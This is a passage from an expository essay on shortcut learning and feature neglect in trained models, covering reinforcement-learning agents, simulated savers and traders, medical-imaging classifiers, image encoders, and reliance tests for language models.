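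Freezing the first layers restricts the family of policies an agent can learn, but a low score in these experiments is not enough to show that the family was too limited and therefore misspecified. Three Pong agents with frozen layers and different random starting weights had 5, 7 and 11 active neurons and scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. Norton suggests that the random layers gave the lowest-scoring agent fewer useful features. But a fully trainable agent with all 64 neurons active also stalled, at 14.4, and only two of 14 attempts with trainable features reached expert level.

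In Freeway, unused inputs have a simpler explanation. The player has to cross a busy road, and an agent that always moves up gets about 65% of the best possible reward without responding to the traffic. In several runs, switching off the active neurons had no effect on the score. Such an agent may model the traffic poorly, but training does little to correct this unless the agent happens to discover a better strategy.

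Removing connections from a network does not necessarily reduce the number of inputs it receives. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) removed 91% of the connections into the hidden layer of agents that played simplified Atari games. In Breakout, each hidden neuron received 36 of the 400 inputs. If 100 such neurons had random connections, the chance that none of them received a particular input would be less than one in 10,000.

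When the hidden weights were random and fixed, random connections worked nearly as well in Breakout as a full set of connections. Connecting each neuron only to nearby pixels gave the worst results in Breakout but the best in Space Invaders, which surprised the researchers because both games seem to depend on nearby pixels. The best connection pattern also changed when the hidden weights could learn. These results concern which connections make learning easy, and the scores do not show which objects the agents used.

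### Savers who stop learning

An agent's policy can also keep it from collecting the data it needs to improve. The greenhouse controller in the earlier example earned 0.75 with the vents shut, and 1 in sunshine or 0 under cloud with them open. Suppose that attention now carries no penalty, but the controller starts by ignoring the sunlight reading. It finds that opening the vents earns 0.5 on average, so it keeps them shut. It then earns 0.75 whatever the weather, so its new data give it no reason to start using the reading.

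Unlike Schwartzstein's student, this controller can record the neglected variable every time, but it lacks experience of the action that would make the variable useful. If it opened the vents in a randomly chosen 10% of its decisions, it would open them in sunshine about 50 times in 1,000 decisions and could learn that this gives a reward of 1. Its average reward would fall by 0.025 during the experiment, while using the reading correctly would raise it by 0.125.

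*An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021) studied this kind of feedback in simulated people who decide each year how much to save. A small neural network makes each person's decisions from two inputs, their current wealth and their current productivity, which determines their earnings. The best policy uses both inputs and, in particular, saves some of the extra income from an unusually productive year.

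The savers learn by reviewing remembered years and asking whether they should have moved some spending from one year to the next. For each remembered year, the size and direction of the change to the network depend on

$$\frac{\beta(1+r)}{c_{\text{next}}^2}-\frac{1}{c_{\text{now}}^2},$$

where *c* is consumption, *r* is the interest rate, and β is 0.96, which makes future consumption count slightly less. A positive value means that the person should have saved more.

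Some savers get stuck saving nothing. Their networks output negative savings, but the model does not allow debt, so they save zero. A small change in a network's weights leaves savings at zero, so the gradient is also zero and learning stops. A saver stuck at zero wealth then saves nothing, however productive she is.

Others save far too much, become rich and consume a lot, which makes the terms in the formula small. If consumption in both years is five times as high, the update is 25 times smaller, so these savers correct their mistakes very slowly.

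A third group fails to respond to productivity, or ignores only its rare high values, so these savers spend all of the extra income from a good year. Every network starts with a rule that keeps savings roughly at last year's level regardless of productivity, and some never move far from it. This failure was most common among people with little wealth and almost absent among the rich.

There is good evidence that a network's errors depend on its experience. In Kuriksha's simulations, a fully rational parent makes the decisions for the first 20 years of life while the network learns from the results. At the end of this period, networks from poorer families had larger errors at high levels of wealth, and those from the richest families had larger errors at low levels. The networks had not yet made any decisions, so their own mistakes could not have caused this difference.

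Adding experiences from randomly chosen levels of wealth and productivity also reduced the number of savers who settled on an extreme policy. This supports the feedback explanation, because these experiences include situations that a saver's own policy would avoid. They cannot help a saver whose network outputs negative savings in every situation, because the gradient is then zero for every experience.

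Kuriksha found that savers with the more limited kind of network would need 13.6% more consumption to be as well off as rational savers, compared with 4.3% for savers with a more capable kind. The more capable savers had larger networks, but also more memory, more learning steps and more outside experiences, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from networks that were too small to represent a good policy. Misspecification may have contributed, because Kuriksha also found that a sufficiently simple network could not approximate the best policy well. But with favourable settings and experience from across the range of situations, networks came very close to the best policy.

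### Traders with too many reactions

Even agents that explore freely and cannot affect the signals they see may still use those signals poorly. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained simulated traders to divide their money between one stock and a riskless asset, and compared them with the optimal policy for a trader who knows exactly how the market works.

Each trader sees a measure of the stock's market value and five other characteristics, such as profitability. The optimal policy uses only one weighted sum of these signals, *z*, which contains all their information about the next return. As the theory predicts, the trained traders invested more in the stock when *z* was higher.

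To test whether the traders weighted the signals correctly, Gufler and colleagues changed the signals in ways that left *z* the same. An optimal trader would not respond. The share of money that the trained traders put into the stock had a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.41, depending on the number and wealth of the traders. Choosing the share uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would give a standard deviation of 0.29, so in most cases the traders responded strongly to irrelevant changes.

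This could mean that the traders overreacted to some signals or that they ignored others. Suppose *z* is the sum of two signals. If the first rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, *z* stays the same. A trader who uses only the first signal will still buy more of the stock, as will one who uses both but gives the first too much weight. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to change each signal separately and calculate its reliance ratio.

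The traders' responses to falling prices are closer to evidence of a wrong internal model. Gufler and colleagues simulated a temporary increase in the number of shares, which lowers the price for one period. A rational trader knows that the price will recover and, with wealth equal to 1% of the stock's value, reduces the fall by 2.9%. A trained trader reduced it by only 0.5%. Gufler and colleagues explain that the trained trader treats the lower price as a sign of weaker demand, after which the price would recover only partly.

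That interpretation was reasonable given the traders' experience. The market model otherwise keeps the number of shares constant, so training included no temporary changes in supply for them to learn from. Their implied model was wrong about the new situation, but the lack of relevant data is enough to explain the error without assuming a limit on what the network could represent.

Under ordinary conditions, a single trader with 1% of the stock's value earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for the optimal policy. Weak exploration does not explain this shortfall, because traders chose the share to invest at random during training. They also could not fall into the savers' kind of trap, because their trades did not affect later signals.

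When several traders learn at once, the random trades each one makes to explore add noise to the prices the others learn from. With five traders who together have 10% of the stock's value, returns were 3.0 percentage points below the optimal benchmark. Gufler and colleagues attribute a loss of 1.0 point to the other traders' exploration and 2.9 points to the difficulty of learning a good response even when the others do not explore. The other traders' mistakes offset 0.9 points of these losses by leaving more profit to find.

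Noise in the returns is a more likely cause of the traders' errors than a limited model family. Before the traders entered the market, the public signals explained only about 13% of the variance in price changes. The traders' networks had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, which should be enough to approximate a policy that depends on one weighted sum. Training the same networks for longer in the same market would show whether their response to irrelevant changes fades.

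## Evidence from models trained on natural data

Gufler and colleagues could calculate the best policy for their simulated traders, so they knew when a response was wrong. Researchers can't do this for a model that reads chest X-rays, because the images contain many features that no experimenter planted. They have to infer how useful each feature should be.

Researchers usually start by suspecting that a classifier relies on a particular feature. The suspicion may come from a saliency map, a drop in accuracy on data from elsewhere, or a cue that misled an earlier classifier. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists many such cues, including chest tubes, ink circles around suspicious skin lesions, and the rulers doctors use to measure them. Researchers can then test the classifier on data from another source or edit the suspected feature. They can also change the training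 data and train a new network, which gives better evidence about why the network relies on the feature.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. The earlier example of a metal token that helped a network recognise the hospital comes from this study.

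The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training data | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Joint test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the last row comes from the mix of patients in the joint test rather than from the model's use of a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the joint test, the patient with pneumonia is therefore from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, with no information about their lungs, gives an AUC of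 0.861.

There are no such pairs in Indiana, where the jointly trained network did better than the other two. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these figures are imprecise. At Mount Sinai and NIH, the jointly trained network also did about as well as the networks trained at each hospital alone. It seems to have used the hospital in addition to the medical evidence, rather than in place of it. Using the hospital is the best policy for the pooled patients, because it predicts their labels.

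Zech and colleagues then varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the joint test, which used patients from both, and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the joint test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 on the joint test with unequal rates.

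The type of network and the number of patients stayed the same, so the difference in prevalence is the likely cause of the greater reliance on the hospital. The lower AUC in Indiana is harder to explain, because adding the same amount to every Indiana patient's score would not change their order or the AUC. The amount may have varied because some Indiana X-rays looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did. Or the network may have learned less about lungs because using the hospital to make predictions had already removed much of its error, as in gradient starvation. Some of the drop could also be chance, since there were so few cases.

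### COVID-19 and the limits of outside tests

Early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on even more misleading data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a common training setup in which all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

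DeGrave and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop. A smaller network and a logistic regression had the same problem, so reducing the model's capacity did not help. Counting patients as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either, which suggests that different definitions of a positive case did not cause the drop.

Radiographers put a marker on each X-ray to show left and right, and the style of marker differed between collections. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks relied on the markers. They may also have used the lungs, which saliency maps sometimes highlighted.

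A model can be accurate at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier might detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could do well at every hospital where most patients in the test already had tubes, but miss patients who had not yet been treated.

Researchers can look for shortcuts of this kind by covering the part of the image that should matter. *Mask of Truth* (2024) did this with chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. The published version reports that networks trained on complete chest X-rays did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. Networks trained with a large rectangle over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used tabular data instead of images.

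Covering everything except the lungs also produces a strange image, which may disrupt even a network that normally uses the lungs. Training on covered images avoids this problem but, like removal and retraining, shows only what information the remaining part of the image contains.

Cropping the images to the lungs does not necessarily remove the shortcut. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that networks still used differences between data sources to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia after cropping and several other corrections. The paper suggests that sicker patients may lie down for their X-rays while others stand, or that hospitals may use a particular machine only for COVID-19 patients.

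Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at another hospital, then rose to 0.74 after further training on local data. Differences in patients, equipment or diagnostic practices could each explain the drop. Even when researchers find that a model neglects a feature, they cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is a wrong internal model of the environment, the data or the training process.

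### Scanners and sites in newer medical models

Many recent medical systems build on foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five of them on tissue slides from several scanners. In plots of the models' internal representations, the slides mostly clustered by scanner rather than by specimen. Further training to reduce the differences between scanners improved predictions of the status of EGFR, a gene often mutated in lung cancer. Scanner information therefore seems to have interfered with the task, although the extra training may have helped in other ways.

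*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang added a layer to the tissue model UNI to remove information about the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the information that identified the hospital was therefore unnecessary for detecting disease, though a classifier could still have used it before Zhang removed it.

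*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that probes could identify where a brain scan came from using an untrained model, so training may not be the source of this information. Sites differ in the people they recruit as well as in their equipment, so removing site information may also remove real differences between patients.

### Camera traces in image encoders

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of the camera and processing that produced them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Probes could often identify the JPEG compression level from these numbers. They could also identify the camera's manufacturer well above chance, even with 95% of the photograph covered to hide its subject.

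To test whether these traces affect predictions, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same scene in a collection. One encoder was nearly perfect when the unrelated photographs came from a different type of camera than the given photograph, but it was right less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

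Ramos and colleagues suspected that the training methods were partly responsible but could not identify the cause. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, points to correlations in the training data. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the camera can help a network match a photograph to its caption.

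Stojnić and colleagues tested this by recompressing the training images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They assigned each class one of 22 compression settings, applied it to a chosen share of the images in that class, and gave the rest random settings. They then measured how much compression interfered with classification:

$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{same class}}-A_{\text{other classes}}\right|$$

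The first term is the accuracy when only images from the correct class share the test image's compression, and the second is the accuracy when only images from other classes share it. The classifier chooses the class of the most similar images. If compression has no influence, Δ is zero.

Probes could barely identify compression when it was unrelated to class. As compression and class became more correlated, probes identified compression more accurately, and compression interfered more with classification. Networks trained on captioned photographs showed a similar increase in interference when camera settings were more strongly correlated with the subject, but the probe results were less clear.

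Attempts to reduce the problem show most clearly the difference between containing a trace and using it. The researchers altered the colours and sharpness of training images, added a layer after training to remove compression information, or did both. The table gives interference in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

| Method | Probe accuracy for compression | Interference (Δ) | Classification accuracy |
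|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3 | 2.7 | 78.2 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 1.4 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 0.8 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 0.3 | 76.5 |

A probe could recover about the same amount of information with each of the two separate methods, but the added layer reduced interference more. The probe still beat chance (about 17%) with both methods, although compression had almost no effect on classification. The interference test also uses an especially misleading arrangement of images, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

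These experiments come much closer to identifying a cause than probing a finished network would. The same type of network relied more on compression when compression predicted the class, so the training data caused the increase.

### Choosing an optimisation algorithm

In most natural data, researchers can only argue that a feature ought to be irrelevant, but Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found a case where they could prove it. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will find a lower value of a mathematical function. The functions are artificial ones from a standard benchmark, but nobody deliberately added a shortcut to them.

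Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so replacing the values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 4 and 9 doesn't change how they search or what the correct prediction is. But it does change many features that describe the function. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values of the test functions in this way and measured the models' accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

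| Features given to the model | R², original functions | R², stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 standard features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching leaves unchanged | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Standard features calculated from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Value-based and rank-based features together | About 0.85 | At most 0.25 |

The model in the last row had all the features that gave the rank-based model an R² of 0.66, but it failed when the values changed, so it must have relied heavily on features that the algorithms could not use.

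Tanaka and colleagues then added stretched functions to the training data. This raised the R² of the model with both sets of features to 0.69 on functions stretched in other ways. Adding the same number of ordinary functions instead gave at most 0.27. The model could therefore make good predictions from these features, and the original data lacked variety rather than quantity. Two methods based on decision trees had the same problem, so the problem does not depend on how neural networks train.

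The irrelevant features may have helped because the training and test sets contained different versions of the same 24 functions. A model that can identify the function can predict the algorithm that usually performs best on it, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital, but this helps only when the same functions reappear. When the researchers tested the models on new functions, every model did worse than predicting the average. The main comparison also became inconclusive when they accounted for chance in which functions were included in the benchmark.

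### Texture or shape

Findings about which features image classifiers rely on can depend heavily on the method of measurement. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

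In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture included colours and parts of outlines, and that it filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed images to reduce texture, removed their colour, or cut them into squares and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table gives the results as percentages of the original accuracy.

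| Observer or network | Parameters (millions) | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 25.6 | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 25.6 | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

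Reducing texture hurt the basic ResNet50 much less than breaking up small shapes did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture.

Conflict tests and suppression tests can give different results for the same network. As with the tags on hand X-rays, a conflict test shows which feature has more influence, while a suppression test shows whether the network stays accurate without one of them. Suppose a network gives 5 points to the class suggested by texture and 4 to the class suggested by shape. It always follows texture when the two conflict, but it loses no accuracy when texture is removed from an ordinary picture, because the correct class still wins with the 4 points from shape.

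The suppression test also weakened the features by different amounts. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This difference could explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates edges between the squares, and such edges do not occur in normal photographs.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The "texture" in the 2019 images included small parts of shapes, and the basic ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle. Both results are consistent with a network that relies more on small details than on an object's overall outline. The studies differ mainly on whether those details are texture or local shape.

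Burgert and colleagues also trained the same type of network on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. This could be sensible, since colour helps in diagnosing skin disease and a field seen from above may have little shape to recognise. Without an optimal classifier for comparison, the differences do not show that any of the networks used too little of a feature.

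### Larger and newer models

Newer training methods can make a network less dependent on a single kind of feature. After the 6-by-6 shuffle, the ResNet50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, while the older ResNet50 kept 28%. The two networks have the same design and size, so a limit on what the network could represent can't explain the older one's result. However, modern training often includes images with missing or altered parts, so the newer network may have done better because it had trained on more damaged images.

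A network's size is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it keeps. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy, although it is slightly larger than ResNet50. ViT and CLIP ViT are the same size but kept 64% and 76%. The largest networks in the comparison did better on average, but they also differed in design and training, so their size may not be the reason.

More training data can also increase reliance on irrelevant features. Stojnić and colleagues compared networks trained on the usual version of ImageNet with networks trained on a larger version that has about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more information about image compression and cameras, and this information interfered more with their predictions. Compression was more closely correlated with class in the larger version, although small differences in training may also have contributed to the result.

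A network can make better use of shape and still rely on traces that people cannot see, so it is hard to support a general claim that newer models use more of the relevant features. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, was the closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests. But Ramos and colleagues found that models trained in this way were the most sensitive to compression and camera type.

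### Altering the input of a language model

Researchers can edit a single fact in a language model's input and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The tests of stated reasons described earlier similarly inserted cues into the text. These cues can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, but they do not measure how much it uses the relevant facts.

Deleting a relevant fact from a question can give a misleading result about whether a model relies on that fact. Suppose a question gives a train's speed as 60 kilometres per hour and asks how far it travels in two hours. If a model still answers 120 when the speed is missing, it may have ignored the speed in the original question. It may also have used the speed originally, then guessed a common value or remembered the question from training when the speed was missing.

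Changing the speed to 70 is a better test because the correct answer changes from 120 to 140. A model that answers 140 has probably used the new speed, while one that still answers 120 has not. Researchers can also calculate a reliance ratio by dividing the change in the model's answer by the change in the correct answer. If the model's answer rises by 5 instead of 20, the ratio is 0.25.

A low ratio could still arise because the model saw the original question many times in training, or because it can't do the calculation. Testing it on new questions with unfamiliar numbers would help separate these explanations. If it used the speed correctly in those questions, it would clearly be able to represent the relationship, and memory of the original question would be the more likely reason for the mistake.
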